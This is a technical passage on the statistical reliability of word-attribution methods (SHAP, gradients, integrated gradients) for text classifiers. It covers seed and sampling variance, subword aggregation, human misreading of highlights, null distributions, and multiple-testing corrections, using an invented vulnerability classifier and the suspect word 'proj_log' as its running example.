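SHAP has another source of randomness if it fills hidden places with values from randomly chosen background examples. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, used 100 such examples per run, a common choice in SHAP tutorials. In one case, a classifier denied an applicant a loan with high confidence, and two runs explaining that decision shared none of their top three features. Summarising the background data into clusters made repeated runs agree more but increased systematic error, so the scores could be far from those computed with the full training data.

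### Retraining the same model

Training also depends on a random seed, which determines the starting weights of new layers, the order of the training examples and which parts of the network are temporarily switched off. To measure the seed's effect, developers have to retrain the model with different seeds and compute attributions for the same inputs each time.

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, did this with four datasets: financial news headlines, the film reviews in SST2 and IMDB, and biographies labelled with the person's profession. They combined each dataset with BERT, RoBERTa, and a smaller version of each. These four models are pretrained encoders, networks that turn a text into an internal representation. New layers on top of the encoder chose the class.

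For each of the 16 combinations, they trained two models that differed only in the initial weights of the layers above the encoder. The two models made the same prediction on the vast majority of test texts, and the team compared attributions only on those texts. They took the top 25% of tokens from each model and divided the number of tokens in both sets by the number in at least one of them. They then repeated the comparison between the first model and an "untrained" one. These are the average overlaps:

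| Method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

Chance alone would give an overlap of about 14%, because two random sets that each contain a quarter of the tokens share 1/16 of all tokens on average and together cover 7/16 (1/16 ÷ 7/16 = 1/7). An overlap of 68% means that about eight of every ten top tokens are the same in both models, and 56% means about seven. So retraining replaces two or three of every ten tokens a developer would look at first, but the overlap is still far above chance.

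The column for the untrained model is more worrying. With the plain gradient, a trained classifier's attributions usually overlapped about as much with an untrained model's as with its twin's. The two overlaps were within 10 percentage points of each other in 14 of the 16 combinations for the plain gradient, 12 for SmoothGrad, 7 for integrated gradients and none for SHAP.

"Untrained" is a misleading name, though, because Zafar and colleagues randomized only the weights in the layers above the encoder. They kept the first model's encoder, which makes up almost all of the network, so the gradient scores may mostly reflect which tokens this encoder is sensitive to. That would still be a problem for anyone looking for shortcuts, because a word could score high for reasons that have little to do with how the model chooses a class.

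The result also depends on how the slopes are combined into a single score. Zafar and colleagues used the L2 norm, which discards their signs. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) summed integrated gradients with their signs for a BERT model trained on SST2. After the top layer was randomised, the scores had almost no similarity to the original ones, though the test used only about ten texts. A random top layer can reverse the sign of a token's score without changing its size much, which may explain why the difference did not show up in the L2 norm.

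### Do retrained models use different words?

Zafar and colleagues suggest that redundancy in text could cause the disagreement between trained models. If a review calls a film "brilliant" and "moving", either word is enough to recognise the review as positive. One model could rely mostly on "brilliant" and another mostly on "moving". Their attributions would differ, though each would be correct for its own model.

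Zafar and colleagues call their twin models almost functionally equivalent because they nearly always predict the same class, but agreement on the original texts doesn't show that the models would react the same way if "brilliant" were deleted. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that models with identical performance can differ arbitrarily in their internal mechanisms. The overlap figures therefore combine attribution errors with real differences between models, and can't show how much each contributes.

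Whether these real differences matter depends on the claim. Developers checking whether their deployed classifier relies on `proj_log` need a correct answer only for that model. Researchers who claim that training on a dataset makes classifiers rely on `proj_log` need to see the effect in several retrained models.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) argue in *Attention is not not Explanation* that attention weights, which determine how much each position contributes to a model's internal summary of a text, can provide an explanation without being the only possible one. To find out how much the weights normally vary, they trained LSTMs with eight different seeds. The weights were surprisingly stable for film review sentences, which average 19 tokens. In hospital discharge notes, which average 1,858 tokens, they varied quite arbitrarily for patients without diabetes. Longer texts probably offer more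 redundant evidence, but the two tasks also differ in other ways.

If only one word distinguishes the classes, retrained models should give similar attributions. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert, 2026) tested this with 10,000 ten-word sentences, where one class always contained the name "John" and the other "James". They fine-tuned 200 copies of RoBERTa with different seeds and selected 100 that performed equally well. They scored the tokens with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network to the tokens and involves no random sampling. They correlated each model's scores with the average of the others. The correlation was close to 1, and only the name received a high score.

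The team then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. The correlation for that class fell to about 0.7, while random scores would give about 0. Part of the remaining agreement came from higher scores at the beginning and end of the sentences, where no word identified the class. These higher scores remained after averaging over 100 models, so they look like a systematic error.

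This experiment suggests that if `proj_log` is a strong shortcut that no other word can replace, its score should stay high when developers retrain the model. But a stable score does not prove that a word is a shortcut, since the words at the ends of the sentences also had fairly stable scores.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, compared ten BERT models from the MultiBERTs collection. These models were pretrained from different random weights, so they differ more than the twins of Zafar and colleagues. The team fine-tuned the models on SST2, then compared the top 25% of tokens and the full token rankings for all 45 pairs. Attributions from gradient methods matched less closely across the pairs than those from ALTI, the team's own method, which tracks how each layer mixes information from different tokens.

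But ALTI leaves out the classification layer on top of the network, which is one of the places where the models differ. A bad method can also easily produce agreement between models. For example, ranking tokens by length would give the same result for every seed.

All these seed experiments, including the latest, used models that are small by current standards. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) fine-tuned DistilBERT with five seeds and found that the order of 14.5% of neighbouring token pairs was unstable. It used attention scores and describes the result as preliminary. Retraining a model with billions of parameters takes much more compute, so developers are less likely to know how much its attributions depend on the seed.

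### The words around it

A word's effect depends on its context, as with "not" in "not bad", and a useful attribution method should reflect this. Developers can measure how much a word's score varies with context by holding the model fixed, using enough samples to make sampling noise negligible, and computing the variance of the score across inputs.

More inputs make the average score more precise, but they don't reduce the spread of the scores. If the average for `proj_log` comes mostly from a few functions with very high scores, the developers should find out what those functions have in common.

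Context can also change scores when it shouldn't. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) tested three generative models on ten prompts each. It added one insignificant token to the end of each prompt and compared the sets of important tokens before and after. By Zafar and colleagues' measure, the overlap was 0.62 for a version of GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and 0.44 for Claude 2.1. Scores can evidently be unstable for larger models too, but ten prompts are very few, and newer models have replaced all three. To isolate the effect of the extra token, one would also need the overlap between two runs on the unchanged prompt.

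### Adding up the variance

Suppose that developers train *m* models with different seeds, explain the same *n* inputs with each model, and repeat every explanation *r* times. If the random effects are independent, the variance of the word's mean score is

Var(mean) = σ²(seed)/*m* + σ²(context)/*n* + σ²(seed × context)/(*mn*) + σ²(sampling)/(*mnr*)

The seed term describes how much the word's average score differs between models, and the context term describes how much it differs between inputs. The seed × context term covers cases where retraining raises the score in some inputs and lowers it in others. The last term is noise from rerunning the attribution method.

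For `proj_log`, assume variances of 0.10 for context, 0.02 for seed × context and 0.04 for sampling. They add up to 0.16, which is the square of the 0.40 standard deviation across functions. Also assume a seed variance of 0.01, which the developers can't estimate because they trained only one model.

| Models | Functions | Runs each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 0.108 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 0.106 |
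| 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 100 | 1 | 0.045 |

With one model, extra runs or functions help little because the standard error can't fall below 0.1. Training ten models cuts it by more than half. The earlier standard error of 0.04 left out the seed term, and that omission is right for a claim about this particular classifier. A claim about what the training data teach models in general has to include the term, which puts the average of 0.12 about 1.1 standard errors from zero instead of three.

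Estimating the seed term takes more than two seeds per model. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025), which looks for words linked to exam questions that disadvantage certain groups, retrained each of its two models with one additional seed. Two seeds are enough to notice that the top words change, but they give only a very rough estimate of the variance.

Borrowing estimates from other experiments is also risky. With tabular data, Hwang and colleagues found that retraining usually caused more disagreement than SHAP's sampling on small datasets (392 and 988 rows), while sampling caused more on datasets with about 45,000 rows. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) breaks down the variance of a different kind of score, a grade for automatically written descriptions of a model's internal features. For the language model Apertus-8B, paraphrasing accounted for 57% of the variance under one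 grading method and 5% under another.

The formula leaves out systematic error. If a method is off by *b* on average, the expected squared error of the mean is Var(mean) + *b*², and averaging over more models, inputs or runs does not reduce *b*.

### Splitting a word into pieces

Tokenizers often split rare words into several tokens, so a word's score depends on how the token scores are combined. If `proj_log` becomes `proj`, `_` and `log`, with scores of 0.09, 0.01 and 0.02, the word's score is 0.12 when they are summed and 0.04 when they are averaged.

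When a tokenizer splits a word into pieces, the word's score can be either the sum or the average of the pieces' scores. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds up the pieces' SHAP values, which keeps the total across all words the same. *More Than Words* (2021) averages the scores, for example for "ailments", which its tokenizer split into "ai", "lm" and "ents". Averaging can hide a high-scoring piece among several unimportant ones. Adding favours words with many pieces if the method only produces positive scores, as the L2 norm does. Project-specific names in code are especially prone to both problems because tokenizers tend to split them.

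Treating each piece as a separate token type causes other problems. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) gives the example of "spending", which a tokenizer can split into "sp" and "ending". A list of high-scoring token types would combine this "ending" with the same piece from unrelated words. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (2024) found high attributions for negative affixes (such as "un-") that turn a word's sentiment negative. Such an affix could appear on the list as a suspected shortcut even though the model is handling the words correctly.

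The rule for combining the scores of a word's pieces distorts the word's score in the same way in every function, so more data doesn't remove the distortion. Developers can check whether `proj_log` still ranks high when they add the pieces' scores, average them, or treat the whole word as one unit. The attribution library Captum lets users define such units. For Shapley values, the score of the whole unit can differ from the sum of the pieces' scores, because the calculation no longer adds or removes the pieces separately.

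### How people misread highlights

A correct score can still mislead when people see it as a coloured highlight. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 150 short review sentences to 50 online workers. The highlight colours were random, but the workers were told that they showed how important each word was to a model. The workers rated the importance of one word in each sentence from 1 to 7, giving 7,500 ratings.

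Colour had by far the strongest influence on the ratings, but people also rated longer words higher, up to about eight characters, and words in longer sentences lower. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings too, probably because people confused what mattered to the model with what mattered to them. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they didn't see why it would be important. Such a reader could easily miss that a classifier relies on punctuation.

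Ratings also rose as the session went on. The effects of word length, sentence length and presentation order appeared again when 25 German speakers rated German sentences. Word length also affected ratings when the colours showed real integrated gradients.

A word's neighbours also affect how important readers think it is. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw SHAP values. With random scores, people rated a moderately coloured word as more important if the word on its left had a higher score and the two formed a phrase, as in "New York". They rated it as less important if the higher-scoring neighbour was unrelated. SHAP values also produced neighbour effects, but partly in different places, so there is no simple correction.

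Asking more people averages out personal habits, such as giving generally high ratings, but not tendencies that most readers share. A different display can help. In experiments by Schuff and colleagues, bar charts removed the effect of word length. Software that averages the scores directly avoids the problem, unless developers first choose the suspicious words by looking at highlights.

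## Testing a word over many inputs

If a word occurs 400 times in the test data, an attribution method produces 400 scores for it. To test whether the word scores high systematically, developers combine these scores into one statistic and work out how large it could get by chance.

### Combining the scores

Three measures are commonly used to summarize a word's scores across inputs. The signed mean averages the scores with their signs. The mean absolute value drops the signs before averaging. The top-*k* share is the share of inputs in which the word ranks among the *k* highest-scoring tokens. The table applies these measures to three invented words that each occur once in the same four functions, on the assumption that any score above 0.2 ranks in the top five.

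| Word | Scores | Signed mean | Mean absolute value | Top-five share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `flags` | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0% |
| `retry` | 0, 0, 0, 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25% |
| `len` | 0.4, −0.4, 0.4, −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 50% |

`flags` and `retry` have the same mean, although `flags` raises every score a little and `retry` matters in only one function. `len` has the largest effects, but its positive and negative scores cancel out, so sorting the words by signed mean would miss it.

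Averages hide opposite effects in other kinds of data too. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) simulated an outcome that rises with one variable when a second variable is positive and falls equally fast when the second is negative. A plot of the average effect made the first variable look almost irrelevant. They recommend also plotting the effects for individual cases. For a word, a histogram of its scores serves the same purpose.

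The mean absolute value avoids the cancellation, but noise increases it. If the scores of a word with no effect are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.20, their mean absolute value is 0.16. For a word with the same spread and a signed mean of 0.05, it is 0.165, so a small but steady push towards one class barely changes this statistic.

The top-*k* share ignores the size of the scores and depends on the length of the input. If the ranking is random, a given token makes the top five 25% of the time in a function of 20 tokens, but only 1% of the time in a function of 500. Repetition also raises a word's chance of making the top five. In a function of 100 tokens, the chance rises from 5% for a word that occurs once to 19% for a word that occurs four times.

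Even a correct average can be a poor guide to individual inputs. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) studied GPT-2 Small with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features. They trained two small classifiers to predict the sentiment of film review sentences from these features and computed SHAP values for each feature. They then switched off single features and recorded how the language model's score for "wonderful" relative to "awful" changed.

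Among the features active in a sentence, SHAP values for that sentence correlated weakly and positively with the direction of the change (0.14 for one classifier and 0.09 for the other). SHAP values averaged over 2,000 sentences correlated negatively with the direction (−0.31 and −0.44), but their size still correlated with the size of the change (0.29 and 0.37). So averaging kept some information about which features matter, but lost the direction of their effect in a given sentence. Features differ from words, though. Also, the SHAP values were computed for the small classifiers, while the interventions changed the language model.

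The pair also report sign consistency, the share of a feature's scores that have the majority sign. It takes little computation for words. If a word's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.20, about 60% of them are positive, so a developer would know that the word often pushes the prediction the other way.

### Why a ranking always has a top

Suppose the developers of the invented vulnerability classifier switch to an attribution method with smaller scores, and record the score for each occurrence of a word separately. `proj_log` now averages 0.05 over 400 occurrences, with a standard deviation of 0.20. Suppose also that 5,000 other words have no effect, occur only four times each, and have the same standard deviation.

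The average of four such scores has a standard error of 0.20/√4 = 0.10. The highest of 5,000 averages is typically about 3.7 standard errors above zero, or about 0.37. That is seven times the average of `proj_log`, and about 1,500 of the words with no effect would rank above `proj_log`. A list of top words sorted by average attribution would consist mostly of rare words that scored high by chance.

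Dividing by the standard error changes the order. The result is the *z*-score, the number of standard errors between the average and the value expected under the null hypothesis:

*z* = 0.05 / (0.20/√400) = 0.05/0.01 = 5

Because they are testing 5,000 words, the developers can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. At the 5% level, each word needs a p-value below 0.05/5,000 = 0.00001, or a *z* of about 4.4. `proj_log` passes this threshold, but the luckiest word has a *z* of only 3.7.

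These figures use the normal approximation, which treats an average as if it followed a bell curve. This is usually reasonable for 400 independent scores. For four, it works only if the individual scores follow a bell curve themselves, which they may not if, for example, most are close to zero and a few are very large.

The calculation also assumes that the developers know the standard deviation of 0.20. If they estimate it from each word's own four scores, some words will have four similar scores by chance, which gives them a very small standard error and a very large *z*. Even if the scores are normally distributed, over 100 of the 5,000 words with no effect would then exceed 4.4. Using the *t* distribution corrects for this, but with four scores it raises the limit from 4.4 to about 60, which hardly any real effect could reach. It is simpler to exclude words that occur fewer than a minimum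 number of times. The developers should choose this minimum before looking at the scores.

Percentile cuts also flag words when the model has learned no shortcut. *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni, 2026) presents a training method that flags a token as potentially spurious if its absolute attribution exceeds the 75th percentile of its text. This flags about a quarter of the tokens in every text. Of 5,000 words that have no effect and occur four times each, about 20 would exceed the cut every time by chance.

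The full method then replaces the flagged tokens with words that a language model predicts, and keeps the rewritten text only if the classifier still predicts the same label. But the version that the researchers recommend skips both steps and only penalises high attributions on the flagged tokens during training.

To check whether the flags are useful, the team compared them with randomly chosen tokens. They trained on reviews of films, products and hotels and tested on tweets. The gap in F1 between the training domains and the tweets was 0.244 with flagged tokens and 0.261 with random ones. The difference is less than two standard errors over eight training seeds, and on product reviews random tokens did slightly better. This is weak evidence that the flags pick out harmful words.

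The best-known warning about such false findings is a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because a standard analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for their number, it found some whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with a BERT model that has random weights and so has learned nothing. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of the model's internal activity still correlate with sentiment at p < 0.05. According to the paper, these correlations would probably not survive a correction.

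### Occurrences that repeat each other

The *z* of 5 for `proj_log` treats all 400 occurrences as independent, but they come from 100 functions with four occurrences each. Occurrences in the same function share their surroundings, so their scores tend to be similar. If *n* occurrences come in groups of *m*, and the scores within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is

*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

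For a correlation of 0.5, this gives 400/(1 + 3 × 0.5) = 160. The standard error rises from 0.010 to 0.016 and *z* falls to 3.2, which is below the Bonferroni limit of 4.4. The developers can get the same result without estimating the correlation if they average the scores within each function, as they did with their first method.

The 100 functions also come from a single project, so the developers have only one independent data point for any claim beyond that project. They can't estimate how much the score of `proj_log` would vary between projects, and 10,000 more functions from the same project wouldn't help. The *z* of 3.2 is still meaningful for a narrower claim about functions of this kind from this project. `memcpy` doesn't have this problem because it appears in many projects, so the developers can average its scores within each one.

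A test on grouped observations can find many significant words. In *From Genes to Tokens*, Pronin and Kazartsev (2026) tested the 5,000 most frequent words in an English corpus for links with particular authors. After a Bonferroni correction, 221 words were significant for H. G. Wells, including "empire" and "tremendous". The study involved no neural classifier, but its observations were not independent either. Pronin and Kazartsev cut the corpus of 75 texts, three by each author, into 10,000-word chunks and counted each chunk as an observation. A word can be frequent in many chunks simply because it belongs to the plot of one novel.

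There are 67,525 ways to choose three texts out of 75. If each text counts as one unit and the authors' names are shuffled among whole texts, no word can get a p-value below 1/67,525, or about 0.000015. This is above the Bonferroni limit of 0.00001, so no word could pass. Pronin and Kazartsev report that many more words passed than under random labels, but they don't say whether they shuffled chunks or whole texts.

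### What to compare the score with

A null distribution is the spread of values a statistic would have if the word had no effect. The *z*-scores above assume that this spread centres on zero. That assumption is false for unsigned scores, such as the L2 norm of a gradient or the mean absolute value. A word with no effect and 400 independent occurrences has a mean absolute value of 0.16 with a standard error of 0.006. That mean is more than 26 standard errors above zero, so every common word would be significant in a test against zero.

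Zero can be the wrong comparison for signed scores too. With a complete method such as SHAP, if the functions containing `proj_log` have 100 tokens each and outputs 3 above the baseline output, their average token scores 3/100 = 0.03. The `proj_log` score of 0.05 is only 0.02 above this background, or about 1.3 standard errors. The word may occur in functions that the classifier scores as vulnerable for other reasons.

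Control words take care of much of this background. For `proj_log`, the developers could choose function names that occur about as often, in similar positions, and that other projects use for logging. They compute the same statistic for each control word and count how many score at least as high as the suspect. If *b* of *B* control words do, the p-value is

p = (*b* + 1)/(*B* + 1)

Sood and Craven (2021) use this formula in *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models* to compare a model's errors on real data with its errors after they shuffle one feature. Adding 1 to both counts treats the real result as one of the possible results, so the p-value is never zero. If 3 of 200 control words match or beat `proj_log`, its p-value is 4/201, or about 0.02.

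If each control name comes from a different project, the spread of their scores also includes differences between projects, which the scores of `proj_log` alone can't reveal. The developers can then at least say whether `proj_log` is unusual among project-specific names. But 200 control words can't produce a p-value below about 0.005, and meeting the Bonferroni threshold for 5,000 tested words would take about 100,000 control words. Control words are therefore better suited to testing a short list of suspected shortcuts. Some control words may also be shortcuts, which would make a real shortcut look ordinary by comparison.

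Position needs a separate comparison, because some methods give higher scores to the beginning and end of a text whatever words are there. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found a large position effect in a related problem, identifying the step at which an AI agent's work went wrong. A rule that always picked the last step, without reading anything the agent did, was right 67% to 96% of the time. They therefore report how much a method gains over the best position-only rule. The methods they tested gained nothing on runs where the agent gave up, though several published systems kept a clear advantage on other data.

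Developers can subtract the average score of other tokens at the same relative position from each token's score. If `proj_log` scores 0.05 and usually appears in the last line of a function, where other tokens average 0.04, its adjusted score is 0.01.

None of these comparisons shows what a model of this kind would do if the training labels had no connection with the text. Permutation importance, or PIMP, which Altmann and colleagues published in 2010, addresses this by shuffling the labels. Applied to words, the idea works as follows:

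1. Shuffle the labels among the training examples, which breaks every real link between words and classes.
2. Train a new model on the shuffled data.
3. Compute the word's statistic for this model on the usual test inputs.
4. Repeat the procedure many times, and compare the statistic of the real model with the results.

Some features get nonzero attribution scores even when a model is trained on meaningless labels. Molnar and colleagues trained a model on 20 random variables to predict a number unrelated to any of them. The model overfitted to accidental patterns in its small training set, and SHAP correctly showed that it used the variables, although none of them helped it predict new data. A word's score should therefore stand out from the scores that such accidental patterns produce.

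The drawback is the amount of retraining, since even a p-value of 0.01 requires at least 99 shuffled models. The result also depends on what the developers shuffle. If most functions in a project have the same label, shuffling labels function by function also breaks the link between project and label. A high score for `proj_log` compared with these models then wouldn't show whether the classifier had learned the word or recognised the project's style.

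Replacing the trained weights with random ones takes much less work. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the whole analysis on such a network and keeping only findings that are stronger in the trained one. The paper applied this test to probes, which are small classifiers used to read information from a model's internal activity. The test removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller, because some results far above chance were no better than those from a random network. The same comparison makes sense for gradient scores, which can be similar in trained and partly randomised classifiers. This is a weak test, as the paper acknowledges, because a random network has learned nothing about language or code.

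### Correcting for the number of tests

Even with a good null distribution, testing many words produces false hits. Molnar and colleagues calculate that 50 independent tests of unimportant features at the 5% level have a 0.92 probability (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of producing at least one. At the same level, testing 5,000 words that have no effect would produce 250 false hits on average.

They also simulated an outcome that depended on two variables and added up to 998 irrelevant ones. Without a correction, PIMP produced considerably more false hits as the number of variables grew. With a Bonferroni correction, false hits rose only modestly, and the test still found both relevant variables every time.

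The number of significant results in a real study can be close to what chance would produce. The uncorrected tables of Xie and Al-Moubayed contain more than 30 tests of whether attribution scores predict the effects of changing a feature. Two had a p-value below 0.05, and Xie and Al-Moubayed point out that this is near the number expected by chance, since 30 tests with no real effect would give 1.5 on average. When they repeated the analysis with ten random draws of 20 features, none of the 150 tests was significant after correction for multiple testing.

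With only 20 features, the tests could have missed a real effect. When Xie and Al-Moubayed used all 116 features, four of eight tests survived for one classifier and two of seven for the other. Three of those four are the same result, because SHAP, integrated gradients and their version of gradient times input give identical scores for a linear classifier.

Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false hit to 5%, but it also causes more misses. Suppose a word's true average is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.20. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the developers need about 126 independent occurrences in a single test, but about 443 when they correct for 5,000 words. A rare shortcut can easily occur fewer times than that.

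Holm's method gives the same guarantee and misses slightly fewer real effects. It sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and compares the lowest with α/*m*, where α is the significance level and *m* the number of tests. It compares the second with α/(*m* − 1), the third with α/(*m* − 2), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all words declared significant. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank *i* with *i*α/*m*, where *m* is the number of words tested and α is the target rate. It then finds the largest p-value within its limit and declares that word and every word ranked before it significant.

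Suppose the developers test ten words that they chose before seeing any scores. The six lowest p-values include 0.0016 for `proj_log`, which corresponds to its *z* of 3.2. The other four are above 0.10.

| Word | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `memcpy` | 0.0001 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| `proj_log` | 0.0016 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 |
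| `strcpy` | 0.0052 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.0150 |
| `free` | 0.0140 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.0200 |
| `size` | 0.0220 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 |
| `tmp` | 0.0310 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.0300 |

Two words pass with the Bonferroni correction, three with Holm and five with Benjamini-Hochberg. `proj_log` passes with all three, although it failed with Bonferroni among 5,000 words. Testing a short list of suspects is much more powerful, but only if the developers didn't choose the list using the same scores.

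In a search through the whole vocabulary, Benjamini-Hochberg would judge `proj_log` by how many other words have p-values at least as low. By chance alone, about 8 of 5,000 words get a p-value of 0.0016 or less. If only 10 words in the data do, most of them are probably false positives. If 160 do, about 5% of them should be false positives, and the method accepts them all. The 5% is an average over the list, so words near the cutoff are more likely to be false positives than those with the lowest p-values.

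Holm is the better choice if even one false alarm would do serious harm, for instance because the developers will delete the word and retrain the classifier. Plain Bonferroni has little advantage over it except simplicity. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a first screening, where the developers will retest every accepted word and can tolerate a few false ones. Its standard guarantee requires tests that are independent or positively related. This may not hold for complete attribution methods, which divide a fixed total among the tokens, so a higher score for one word can mean a lower score for another. A stricter version works for any relation between the tests, but for 5,000 words it divides all the limits by about nine.

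Other methods control the false discovery rate without p-values. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures* (2026) uses the negative scores to estimate how many of the positive ones are due to luck:

estimated false share = (number of scores ≤ −*t*) / (number of scores ≥ *t*)

If 40 features score above a threshold *t* and 4 score below −*t*, an estimated 10% of the 40 are false positives. This estimate assumes that noise is equally likely to raise or lower a score and that real effects are positive, so it doesn't work for gradient norms, which are never negative. Signed word attributions also need care, because a word that really points to "safe" has a negative score and would be counted as noise.

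Model-X knockoffs create an artificial copy of each feature that relates to the other features in the same way but carries no extra information about the label. An original feature is selected only if it is sufficiently more important than its copy for predicting the label. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applied this method to 512 internal features of a sentiment model and selected 129 at a false discovery rate of at most 0.1. The paper calls these features real, but that rate allows for about 13 false ones. Such copies are hard to create for words, because a substitute must fit the sentence without adding information about the label.

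### Many hits from one cause

Corrections for multiple testing reduce false positives from chance, but even a highly significant result can have a misleading cause. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 Small 300 sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They tested which of 24,576 internal features differed between the model's successes and failures. They chose the Holm correction over Benjamini-Hochberg because they planned to interpret every significant feature by hand.

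After the correction, 146 features were significant, but a single phrase, "the keys", accounted for most of these results. The strongest feature had the label "cryptographic keys". The phrase appeared in 45 sentences, and the model failed on 42 of them, compared with 19 of the other 255. Removing those 45 sentences left only 5 significant features.

The strongest feature also ranked first in only one of five runs with differently sampled sentences, so its rank depended largely on the sample. Switching it off didn't improve the model's answers either. The finding about "the keys" was more stable, with a failure rate between 75% and 93% across the runs.

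If `proj_log`, `proj_ctx` and `proj_err` always appear together, all three may pass every correction because the classifier reacts to just one of them or to something else in the project. Developers should group words that occur in the same inputs before counting hits.

### Words chosen for their high scores

Developers often notice a word because it scores high and then test it on the same data. This test is unfair because chance affected which word they chose. In the extreme case, the highest-scoring of the 5,000 words with no effect averaged 0.37, but its expected average on new functions is zero.

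For the same reason, real effects on a list of significant results tend to look larger than they are. With an effective sample of 160, a word must have an estimated average of at least 0.07 to pass the Bonferroni limit for 5,000 words. A word whose true average is 0.05 has about a one in ten chance of passing, and it passes only when random error inflates the estimate by at least 40%.

Choosing features by their scores can also change how those scores correlate with other measurements. For one of their classifiers, Xie and Al-Moubayed measured how well the size of a feature's SHAP value predicted the size of its effect. The correlation was 0.47 among the 20 features with the largest SHAP values, −0.30 among 20 random ones and 0.21 among all 116. The difference could also be due to chance, since correlations vary a lot in samples of 20, but a report based on the top 20 alone would have greatly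 overstated the correlation across all features.

Choosing among methods is also a form of selection. Developers who try four attribution methods with three statistics each and report the most striking result have run 12 tests per word. For 5,000 words, that is 60,000 tests, which raises the Bonferroni limit from 4.4 to about 4.9.

The usual remedy is to choose words on one half of the data and test them on the other. Naagarajan and Streif do this with their positional rules, picking the best rule on a random half of the runs, measuring its accuracy on the other half, and averaging over many splits. They also fix three main tests in advance, correct those for multiple comparisons with Holm's method, and describe everything else as exploratory.

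For words, the developers could take these steps:

1. Divide the projects at random into two halves, keeping all functions from one project together.
2. Compute the scores on the first half and choose, say, 20 words. They can use any statistic here, read the highlights, or follow a hunch.
3. Write down the words, the attribution method, the statistic and the null distribution.
4. Test the 20 words on the second half, with a correction for 20 tests instead of 5,000.
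5. Report the averages from the second half only.

The Bonferroni limit for 20 words is a *z* of about 3.0, against 4.4 for the whole vocabulary, but the split leaves a smaller sample for the test. If the developers split the functions with `proj_log` evenly and its average in the second half is again 0.05, the effective sample is 80 and *z* is 2.2. This is below even the lower limit, so in this case the shorter list doesn't make up for the smaller sample.

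Splitting by project creates a bigger problem, because every function with `proj_log` lands in the same half. The developers then either choose the word from the first half and have nothing to test it on in the second, or never see it when they choose. Splitting by function would avoid this, but both halves would then contain code by the same programmers, so anything peculiar to their project would appear to replicate.

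## Whether the data links the word to the label, and whether it should

If `proj_log` still scores high after every correction, the developers can look in the training data for a reason. Training increases a word's influence when this brings the predictions closer to the labels. Suppose half the training functions are vulnerable. If half of those with `proj_log` are also vulnerable, they push the word's influence up, the safe ones push it down by about as much, and the classifier gains nothing from the word alone. If 80% of the functions with `proj_log` are vulnerable, the pushes don't cancel out. A lexical shortcut therefore normally requires the word to be associated with a label in the training data.

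If the developers find no association between `proj_log` and the label, a shortcut becomes less likely but not impossible. A word can have no association with the label on its own but a strong one in combination with other words. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) point out in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that the association can also come from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of unlabelled text.

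An association between a word and a label doesn't prove that the classifier relies on the word either. If `proj_log` and `proj_ctx` always appear together, word counts can't show which one the classifier relies on.

### Measuring the association

The most common measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a label occurs with the word and how often it occurs overall:

PMI(*w*, *y*) = log( p(*y* | *w*) / p(*y*) )

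PMI is zero if the word makes no difference to the label's frequency, and positive if the label is more common when the word is present. It doesn't account for how many examples contain the word.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a z-statistic instead:

*z* = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀)/*n* )

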